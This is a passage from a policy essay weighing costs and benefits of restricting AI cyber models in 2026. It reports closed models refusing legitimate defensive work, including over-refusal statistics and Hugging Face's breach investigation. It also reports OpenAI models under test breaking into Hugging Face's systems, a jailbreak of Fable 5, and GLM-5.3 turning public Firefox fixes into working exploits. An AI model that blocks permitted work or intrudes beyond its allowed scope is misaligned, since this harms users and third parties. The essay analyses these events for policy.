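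An estimate of what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April has to use the same *e*. If they would have exploited only one flaw in 200, the count of thousands of unpatched flaws greatly overstates the danger of releasing it. At one in 20, releasing it would have been much worse and each early patch was worth more.

The restriction also kept attackers from using Mythos Preview for those five months, regardless of how defenders used the time. But some of the attacks it stopped in spring may have happened in autumn instead, and those count only as postponed.

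### Z.ai's "open shield"

Z.ai argued that defenders needed an "open shield" and that GLM-5.3 would help them. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Z.ai announced these discoveries two weeks before it published the weights, so they are benefits of building the model and using it privately. Z.ai can also run the scans on its own computers without publishing the weights. The 2,436 figure counts flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. If open-source maintainers were as slow to act on Z.ai's reports as on Anthropic's, most of those flaws would have remained unpatched for months.

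The two-week delay also left little time to fix flaws. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so Z.ai's partners could have patched about half of the flaws they found on the first day and a smaller share of those they found later. The delay was more useful for testing safeguards, but Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

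Z.ai's stronger argument, reported by Baptista and Chen, was that open-source developers and small security teams should not have to depend on a few companies for advanced tools. Downloaded weights offer privacy and permanence, and an open model can also be cheaper, which helps attackers as well as defenders. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

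Many of these benefits already existed. Small teams could download GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had already used to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help. Security professionals could apply to Anthropic for access with fewer restrictions, and from October open-source maintainers could get its free scans. The benefit GLM-5.3 added was its improvement over GLM-5.2, for people who could not use the closed models. That benefit may be large for a company that can fix its own code, but it is smaller for a volunteer who already has more reports than they can handle.

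Attackers gained the same step, since they could also download GLM-5.2. They had fewer good alternatives, because defensive programmes vet applicants and would not admit criminals. They also do not have to wait for maintainers. Z.ai's claim is therefore partly right, but the evidence suggests that publication helped capable attackers more than it helped many of the defenders Z.ai had in mind.

Both effects may also have been brief. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, was due to become downloadable by 4 November. Early results suggested that it might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3. If its developer kept to that date, GLM-5.3's release gave attackers and defenders this level of hacking ability about ten weeks sooner than they would otherwise have had it.

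### Lambert's case that an open Mythos would have been fine

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected that an open Mythos would have clearly increased the number of attacks, but thought it would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden jump in risk. He thought advocates of restricting open models had in effect predicted unprecedented harm and were likely to be wrong.

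Other evidence also pointed to a quiet September. The OpenJS Foundation, which coordinates security reports for much of the JavaScript software on the web, paused this work from 17 September to 6 October to give its volunteers a rest. Its staff watched for emergencies, but none came, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). Slightly fewer reports arrived than usual.

But a quiet month is weak evidence. Criminals may need more than a month to build tools around a new model, and those who run it on their own machines leave no record with its developer. GLM-5.3 may also be weaker than Mythos Preview at long attacks, as Barry's index suggests.

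Defenders also had five months to prepare before GLM-5.3 arrived, which they would not have had in April. How much this weakens Lambert's argument depends on how well they used the time. Open-source maintainers had patched so little that their projects would have been only slightly easier to break into in April. The partners had probably fixed much more, so browsers and cloud services might have been considerably more exposed in April. Anyone who credits Glasswing with greatly improving security therefore can't treat a quiet September as proof that an April release would have been harmless. Lambert's argument is more convincing if Glasswing achieved almost nothing.

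Lambert's argument also implies that withholding the model was less valuable. If attackers would have done little with an open Mythos, Anthropic prevented little harm by withholding it, while excluded defenders lost months of access. That would favour a wider release only if those defenders would have done enough with the model to outweigh the increase in attacks that even he expected.

### Patches that show attackers where to look

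Epoch AI tested one use of GLM-5.3 directly. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can see a security fix before users receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 these fixes and having it work out which flaws they repaired. The model then built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

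Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, and the fastest took 12 hours. But the researchers had spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preparing a realistic test environment. They spent about as much trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore pay far more than $1,000 for the first attack, though later ones would be cheap. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

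Given this result, *F* in the formula above should count installed fixes, because a fix protects users only after they install it. Until then, it can show attackers where to look. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla write hundreds of fixes, but each one that appeared in public early also gave attackers a clue. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates every week, which may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

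The experiment with GLM-5.3 also helped Firefox users. Attacks on the latest versions needed a further, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Mozilla had either missed the flaw while using Mythos Preview or introduced it later. Without GLM-5.3, another model might have found it.

Epoch had no comparison group using GLM-5.2 or a closed model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the danger GLM-5.3 added. Ament and colleagues say that attacks of this kind used to require considerable expertise or special access to leading models, which suggests the added danger was substantial. They do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

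### From October to December

In the second half of October, a month some people called "Black October", researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in software that much of the web depends on. PHP2Shell affected PHP, the language behind many websites, and Node2Shell affected Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Zorz (2026) reports in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* that Node2Shell came from a flaw in the data-compression software Brotli and that criminals were already exploiting it.

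On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was nervous about it, and he stressed that he was not a security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how people build and update software. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a period of instability. But he still thought some warnings had been exaggerated, such as podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. So far, Lambert had seen technology companies having to work much harder, which he distinguished from public infrastructure failing.

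The October flaws do not show that Lambert was wrong about open models. A disclosure often means that a defender found a flaw and somebody is fixing it, and closed models were finding flaws at the same time as GLM-5.3. To count an attack against GLM-5.3's release, or a fix in its favor, an assessor would need to show that the attackers or defenders used it and could not have done as well with another model. Lambert also mentioned a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but noted that such exchanges have a long history of break-ins, which makes them a poor measure of new harm.

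VulnCheck's November count gives some support to his calmer view, since attackers had exploited so few of the published flaws attributed to Anthropic, and those flaws were only about 0.5% of all flaws published that year. But the count leaves out flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret, which are the kind an open-weight model would be most likely to add.

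## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which defenders could use its best models for finding software flaws. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overrode that choice for 18 days. Security experts protested that the department had hurt defenders and hardly slowed attackers. Their argument depends mainly on whether attackers had better substitutes than defenders.

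### What the department ordered

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a few Glasswing partners could use the less restricted Mythos 5. Two days after the release, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

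Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence for a product when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, however, that the order applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

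Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

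On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" in the United States use Mythos 5 again, including the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

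### The security leaders' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". It had more than 40 signatories that evening, including security executives and researchers from Sophos and Nvidia, and nearly 150 two days later. Their argument has three steps:

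1. Attackers have substitutes. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories wrote that people could get the capability that alarmed the White House from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, or Chinese models such as Kimi.
2. Defenders do not. The signatories did not put it this way, but they wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", and their conclusion requires that defenders could not make up the loss.
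3. The order therefore weakens defenders more than attackers and lowers security.

The first step undermines the second, because security teams can use every model on the signatories' list. If an attacker can use GPT-5.5 instead of Fable 5 to find flaws, a defender can use it to find the same flaws.

The signatories also mocked Fable 5's safeguards, which they said had become a "source of humor" among security professionals on launch day. Stamos told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find all the security bugs. These limits made the model less dangerous but also less useful for defence. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test of AI agents, Fable 5's safeguards sent some tasks to Opus 4.8, which the order left available. Defenders lost nothing by using Opus 4.8 directly for those tasks. Fable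 5 passed 22% of the test's tasks overall, and GPT-5.5 passed 24%.

The signatories had a better case on Mythos 5. Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. Only vetted partners had Mythos 5, so withdrawing it deprived defenders of a tool that attackers lacked, unless a partner had let it leak.

### What each side could use

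OpenAI had offered some defenders an alternative since 7 May. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests from vetted security staff, and an even more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders of critical infrastructure. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, but a source told Axios that it was roughly on par with Mythos Preview (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI released a stronger version on 22 June, ten days into the order.

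The table uses two tests. CyberGym measures how often a model can reproduce known flaws. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives OpenAI's scores. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Its scores come from CAISI, which switched off the American developers' outer layer of safeguards for the test.

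| Model | Defenders' access | Attackers' access | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Withdrawn, then partners from 26 June | None, unless a partner leaked it | 83.8% | – |
| Mythos Preview | Partners only, if at all | None, unless a partner leaked it | – | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted | Only by deceiving OpenAI | 85.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Open, with fewer refusals after vetting | Open, but monitored | 81.8% | 40.7% |
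| Opus 4.8 | Open | Open, but monitored | – | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Download from 16 June | Download from 16 June | – | 21.4% |

It is unclear whether Glasswing partners kept access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, but Axios wrote about the partners' access to Mythos Preview in the past tense. If they kept it, they lost only the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

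GLM-5.2 came out two days after the letter, so it can't support the signatories' claim about what attackers already had. It was also a limited substitute, because in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* it often completed the first stages of a simulated attack but never finished one. It may have been more useful for some defensive work. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that it was competitive in two companies' tests of how well models find flaws and investigate incidents.

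Defenders could therefore use everything attackers could, and some could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber. The second step of the argument holds only if defenders found it harder to switch than attackers did.

### Who could switch more easily

Vetting was an obstacle for some defenders. In OpenAI's example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, but the version for vetted users writes it. A freelance researcher without approval had to apply and wait, and might not qualify for GPT-5.5-Cyber. But Fable 5 also blocked much of this work, so losing it hurt such a researcher less than the signatories implied.

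Company rules can also slow defenders down. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." A bank may need months to approve a new supplier, and may never allow a Chinese model on its servers. Defenders also need permission to test other people's systems, a requirement that attackers ignore.

The order also created legal uncertainty. Mayer Brown warned that any company selling AI tools that find software flaws could face similar treatment if the department extended its reasoning. A security firm might hesitate to rebuild its product around GPT-5.5 if the government could restrict that model next. Stamos told Axios that the order set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). This harm could outlast the order,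 and it doesn't affect attackers who use downloaded models.

Rebuilding tools is often the most expensive part of switching models, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, so most teams could go back to whatever they had used on 8 June.

Attackers had their own reason to avoid closed models. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, explains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that developers log what their users do, so an attacker who tricks a closed model risks revealing his methods and targets. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly so that it could investigate jailbreaks. An attacker who wanted secrecy would have preferred an open-weight model he could run himself to either Fable 5 or GPT-5.5.

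### Saxe's case for wide access

Saxe thought the government had its priorities backwards because it had shut down models that Anthropic's staff could monitor just as GLM-5.2 gave attackers a capable model that nobody could monitor. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026), he argued for making the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

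Saxe gave several reasons to expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. They are also currently losing, so they have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly. Skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they want by traditional methods, so AI adds less to what they can achieve. Saxe also wanted American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he thought it more dangerous for Western companies to depend on Chinese ones.

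The monitoring argument is the most persuasive because it gives a reason why the same closed model would help defenders more than attackers. But some attackers accept the risk of being caught, and Saxe cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies using Claude in their operations. Monitoring can also come too late, since an attacker who has a working exploit keeps it after Anthropic closes the account. The argument cannot support Saxe's proposal for open-weight models, which he accepts would give attackers more capability "in the shadows".

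Saxe also counts the substitutes for Mythos that attackers have, but not the ones defenders have. He cites reports that GLM-5.2 is nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and treats this as a reason not to deny people Mythos. But defenders could use all three models, and if those models were good enough for attackers, they were also good enough for much defensive work. If only Mythos could give defenders a decisive advantage, an attacker who got access to it would gain a lot too.

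The best reply to Saxe is that vetted access can give defenders most of these benefits without relying on attackers' fear of being watched. OpenAI checks who its users are, gives more freedom to those it trusts, and still monitors them. AISI adds that people with access to the best closed systems have a head start of months before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Opening those systems to everyone would shorten that head start over any attacker willing to use them. Saxe could answer that the best models must also reach the companies that build security products. OpenAI does give such companies access, but small teams and volunteers are more likely to be left out.

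This reply supports programmes like Glasswing, however, and not the order, which cut off vetted partners as well as the public.

### Whether supporters counted substitutes

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the order by saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration without a jailbreak, so by that standard they were cyber weapons too. Sacks reasoned as if no other model could do the harm that had been demonstrated. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level of capability Mythos had set, but what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5 was also well below that level.

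Officials had a stronger argument if they feared that a small jailbreak could be a sign that someone would soon unlock the model's full abilities, for which substitutes were much worse. Anthropic called Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and expected that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities in Fable 5. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026).

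Access to Mythos itself had also caused concern. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had learned a couple of weeks earlier that an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to it. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access. If so, officials could have sought to end a single organisation's access in response to a leak, a much narrower remedy than cutting off every partner.

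The case for the order is weaker because the adversary is China's military intelligence service, which can run Chinese models privately and hire skilled hackers more easily than almost any criminal. Its substitution share should therefore be high. One possible exception is distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers. The laboratory would learn less from a weaker substitute, so this harm should be discounted less.

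### The same substitutes for both groups

For the jailbreak that Amazon found, the substitution share is close to 1 for both attackers and defenders, so blocking it prevented almost no attacks and deprived defenders of almost nothing. The same is true of Anthropic's new filter, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws.

Mythos-level abilities need a separate calculation. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5's score was 71% of Mythos Preview's, and GLM-5.2's was 37%. On CAISI's other test, a set of hacking puzzles, the figures were 107% and 60%. These ratios are only a rough guide, because test scores do not measure damage and Mythos 5 may be better than Mythos Preview. But they suggest that vetted defenders had a better substitute than attackers who relied on GLM-5.2, the opposite of what the signatories assumed.

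Suppose that, over the 18 days, attackers with Mythos-level abilities would do 100 points of damage and defenders with them would avert 100. Let *q* be the chance that attackers would have unlocked those abilities in Fable 5 during that time. Shares of 0.7 for GPT-5.5 and 0.4 for GLM-5.2 give these results:

| Substitutes counted | Damage the order prevents | Defence it costs | Order worthwhile if |
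|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 for attackers, none for defenders | 30*q* | 100 | Never |
| None for attackers, GPT-5.5 for defenders | 100*q* | 30 | *q* is above 30% |
| Both models for both groups, but attackers avoid GPT-5.5 | 60*q* | 30 | *q* is above 50% |
| Both models for both groups, and attackers use GPT-5.5 | 30*q* | 30 | Never |

The first row follows the signatories' reasoning and the second follows the supporters'. The third and fourth use the same list of models for both groups and differ only in whether attackers are willing and able to use GPT-5.5 despite its safeguards and monitoring. If Saxe is right that attackers avoid monitored models, the third row is closer to the truth. That row makes the order look better than the fourth does, although Saxe opposed the order. His argument also implies that fewer attackers would have used a jailbroken Fable 5, which reduces the damage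 the order could prevent.

A value of *q* above 50% seems unlikely. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. If the stakes were equal, the order probably lowered security, though by much less than the signatories suggested. The estimate of 30 points of lost defence may also be too high, because open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle and partners got Mythos 5 back after two weeks. But if attackers could do ten times as much damage as defenders could prevent, the threshold in the third row would fall to 5%, and a cautious official could reasonably have supported the order.

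Several records could narrow this range. Anthropic's logs from 9 to 12 June could show whether anyone used the jailbreak to attack real systems. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) repeats a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had done so, but the evidence for this was unclear. The government's evaluation could show how likely officials considered a wider jailbreak. Glasswing partners could compare how many flaws they fixed each week before, during and after the order, and say which models they switched to and how long that took. OpenAI could report how many defenders applied for access in those weeks and how long they waited. Investigators of later break-ins could record whether the attackers had used closed or open-weight models, which would test Saxe's claim that monitoring keeps attackers away from closed models.

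## The Hugging Face breach and the July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used an open-weight one. The US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models at the time, and supporters of open weights immediately cited the case. Within two weeks, most of the American AI industry had signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic had published a reply.

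### What the defenders could actually use

Hugging Face's alert system, which uses a language model to sort security data, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the attackers had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log to closed models through the developers' commercial interfaces. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' safeguards blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

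The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify the passwords and access keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days, and the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials outside the company.

Anyone could pay to use Opus and Fable, and a list of defensive tools on the market that week would have included both, but they were nearly useless for this job. A tool that developers offer to everyone can therefore have a substitution share close to zero for a particular defender, and an assessor can find this out only by checking whether the tool will do that defender's work.

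When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, one of its product executives told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would at first block some harmless requests. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) had already measured how often models refuse honest defenders in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They collected 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live systems against professional attackers in an American competition. Counting evasive answers as refusals, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack. The models refused no requests about log analysis, so the attack code inside the logs, rather than the task itself, probably caused the trouble at Hugging Face.

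The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers resubmitted the refused requests without the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated agent working through thousands of log entries may fail. The models in the study are old, so current ones may behave differently.

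Campbell and colleagues conclude that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can use models without safeguards. But defenders can use those models too, as Hugging Face did, unless their employers forbid it. The study also did not measure how often the same closed models refuse attackers. If safeguards can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, they probably also obstruct an attacker who sends the same material. In that case, GLM-5.2 gave both investigators and attackers help they could not get from Fable.

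Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders needed the same capabilities (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). An attacker can ignore safeguards only by defeating them or by using a model that has none. Open weights are the easiest way to get such a model, so Delangue's argument partly assumes that attackers already have them, in which case defenders have them too.

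Some defenders may also be unable to use open weights. Hugging Face has the hardware and staff to run a large model during an emergency. One reader of its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations could get useful help from Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model, or would be defenceless without an expensive server. Another replied that four small desktop machines were enough to run GLM-5.2. Even so, a hospital with nobody who can set them up would be no better off during an attack than Hugging Face was with Fable.

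### Without GLM-5.2

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American closed models that it tried first, and so could not have defended its network. He overlooks open-weight models from outside China, such as those of Meta or the French developer Mistral. He also overlooks that people could have read the logs, though this would have taken them days.

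Nobody has tested how well another open-weight model would have done. GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open-weight models at the end of June (James, 2026, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*), so the next best would probably have done somewhat worse. The Chinese developer Moonshot had just introduced Kimi K3, which was closer to the best closed models, but *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Andrew Ng, 2026) noted that its weights had not yet been released.

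A few weeks later, Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in his team's open-source program. He writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) that one stopped early and the other's software tried to switch to a weaker model. His team completed the review with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng did not compare the two models' results, but his account suggests that one open-weight model can often replace another. Hugging Face likewise advises defenders to have "a capable model" ready on their own machines, without insisting on GLM-5.2.

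The release of one model can save much less time than open weights save as a class. Suppose, using invented figures, that the log analysis took Hugging Face 6 hours with GLM-5.2 and would have taken 9 hours with the next-best open-weight model and 72 hours by hand. Releasing GLM-5.2 then saved 3 hours, while open weights as a class saved 66. If three other open-weight models could each have done the work in 6 hours, none of the four releases saved any time by itself, although together they still saved 66 hours. The asbestos mines case has the same structure, except that the mines jointly caused a harm and the model releases jointly caused a benefit.

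The figure of 66 hours also depends on what closed models could have done. Anthropic and OpenAI already had programmes that relaxed safeguards for approved security professionals, as *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reported in June. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026). If Hugging Face had joined beforehand and a less restricted closed model could have analysed the log in 8 hours, open weights as a class would have saved it only 2 hours. They would also have kept stolen credentials off another company's servers, which may matter more than the time saved.

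The harm from GLM-5.2 needs the same deductions. A criminal who uses it to write malicious code could often have used the next-best open-weight model, so little of the blame for that crime belongs to the release, even if much of it belongs to open weights as a class. Nobody can compare the benefits and harms by counting known cases, because Hugging Face had good reason to publish how GLM-5.2 helped it, while a criminal would keep quiet. In the same month, the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, but Forlini does not say which model carried it out.

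The Hugging Face attackers were closed models, so no restriction on open weights would have stopped them. Ng took the incident as proof that open models increase safety by making defence easier. The incident shows that they can make defence easier, but it provides no evidence about how much they help attackers.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had defended the June export order, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If Chinese models do these tasks equally well, removing the American safeguards would add little harm and little defence, although it would help defenders who cannot run a Chinese model. If the American models are better, removing the safeguards would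 help both defenders and attackers more. Sacks's rule would also have counted against the June order, since other public models could already do what alarmed the government then.

### The letter of 24 July

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distilling American models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter opposing such restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first version of the letter, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August and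 named OpenAI as a later signer. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the August version, lists about 270, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" beyond those of AI in general, because the developer loses control of a published model and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This fairly describes the harm that open weights add compared with closed models.

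The signatories are less careful when they next argue that defenders need advanced AI comparable to what attackers use. Like the security leaders who opposed the export order, they assume that attackers already have advanced AI but overlook that defenders can get it from the same places. The Hugging Face case supports their argument where a closed model refuses to help a defender, but only if attackers can get around the same refusal more easily.

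The signatories also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can be broken into, misused, or fail in ways outsiders don't notice. That is a good reason to subtract the harm closed models would cause anyway from the harm of open weights. But the signatories don't also subtract the benefits closed models would provide anyway. For example, they credit open weights with letting start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, but customers of closed models avoid that cost too. Other benefits they list, such as keeping data in-house and not being tied to one supplier, do depend on having the weights.

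Nvidia treated risks and benefits more unequally in a separate announcement on 27 July, when it launched an alliance to promote open models for security. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* quotes the company as saying that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". Nvidia then argued that defenders are held back when they cannot inspect advanced AI and run it themselves. It described the risks as common to all models and the defensive benefits as special to open ones, although closed models can also provide much of AI's help to defenders.

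The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but several of the benefits they cite are predictions, such as the suggestion that AI safety may depend on openness. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the same unequal standard of proof in the academic dispute two years earlier.

They also warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. If foreign developers would publish equivalent models, American restrictions would prevent little misuse and deprive users of few benefits, as NTIA's similar point about foreign weights implied. The United States would mainly lose the business and influence that come from making the models, and the security of not depending on a foreign supplier.

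Companies on both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips and gains when people run more models, and Hugging Face's business is built on open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, was preparing to go public, and would face less competition if the government restricted open ones. OpenAI was in the same position but signed the letter anyway. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided saying directly that he opposed a ban on Chinese models but told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). These interests are a reason to check each company's arguments, but they cannot show which arguments are wrong.

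### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He said this danger did not depend on whether the models had open weights, so he did not count it as a harm of releasing weights.

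His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models might have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones in these cases, since developers can't easily apply safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them. He was comparing open models with closed ones, as the signatories do when they describe the distinct risks, rather than counting the full harm.

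He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He does not say that people could get these benefits through a controlled interface. On the central comparison, his baseline is better matched than Nvidia's.

His recommendations don't count harms and benefits evenly. He wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China, and notes that this would also reduce the danger of misuse by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Those models include some of the free ones he calls a public good, and Hugging Face needed one of them, GLM-5.2. Anyone who credits chip controls with preventing attacks by delaying Chinese open-weight models must also count the delayed benefits against them.

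Amodei also wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. These tests would measure only harms. A test that shows a model can analyse and write malicious code is also evidence that it could help an investigator, and Amodei does not say how a regulator should count that. Testing one model's abilities also would not show how much it adds to the models people can already download.

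Amodei rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence could take years. Biology also provides the best case for a controlled interface, although he does not make it in the post. Vaccine developers are few and easy to identify, so a company with a closed model can vet them in advance and keep everyone else behind safeguards. Substitutes for open weights would then supply much of the benefit and little of the harm. In computer security, by contrast, almost every organisation is a defender, and even one as well known as Hugging Face had not been through OpenAI's vetting when it was attacked.

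### One new release

The letter and Amodei's post are about policy towards open weights in general, but people use the same arguments to judge particular models. Suppose people would do the following amounts of harm and good with the AI available in three worlds. The numbers are invented and describe computer security and ordinary business use.

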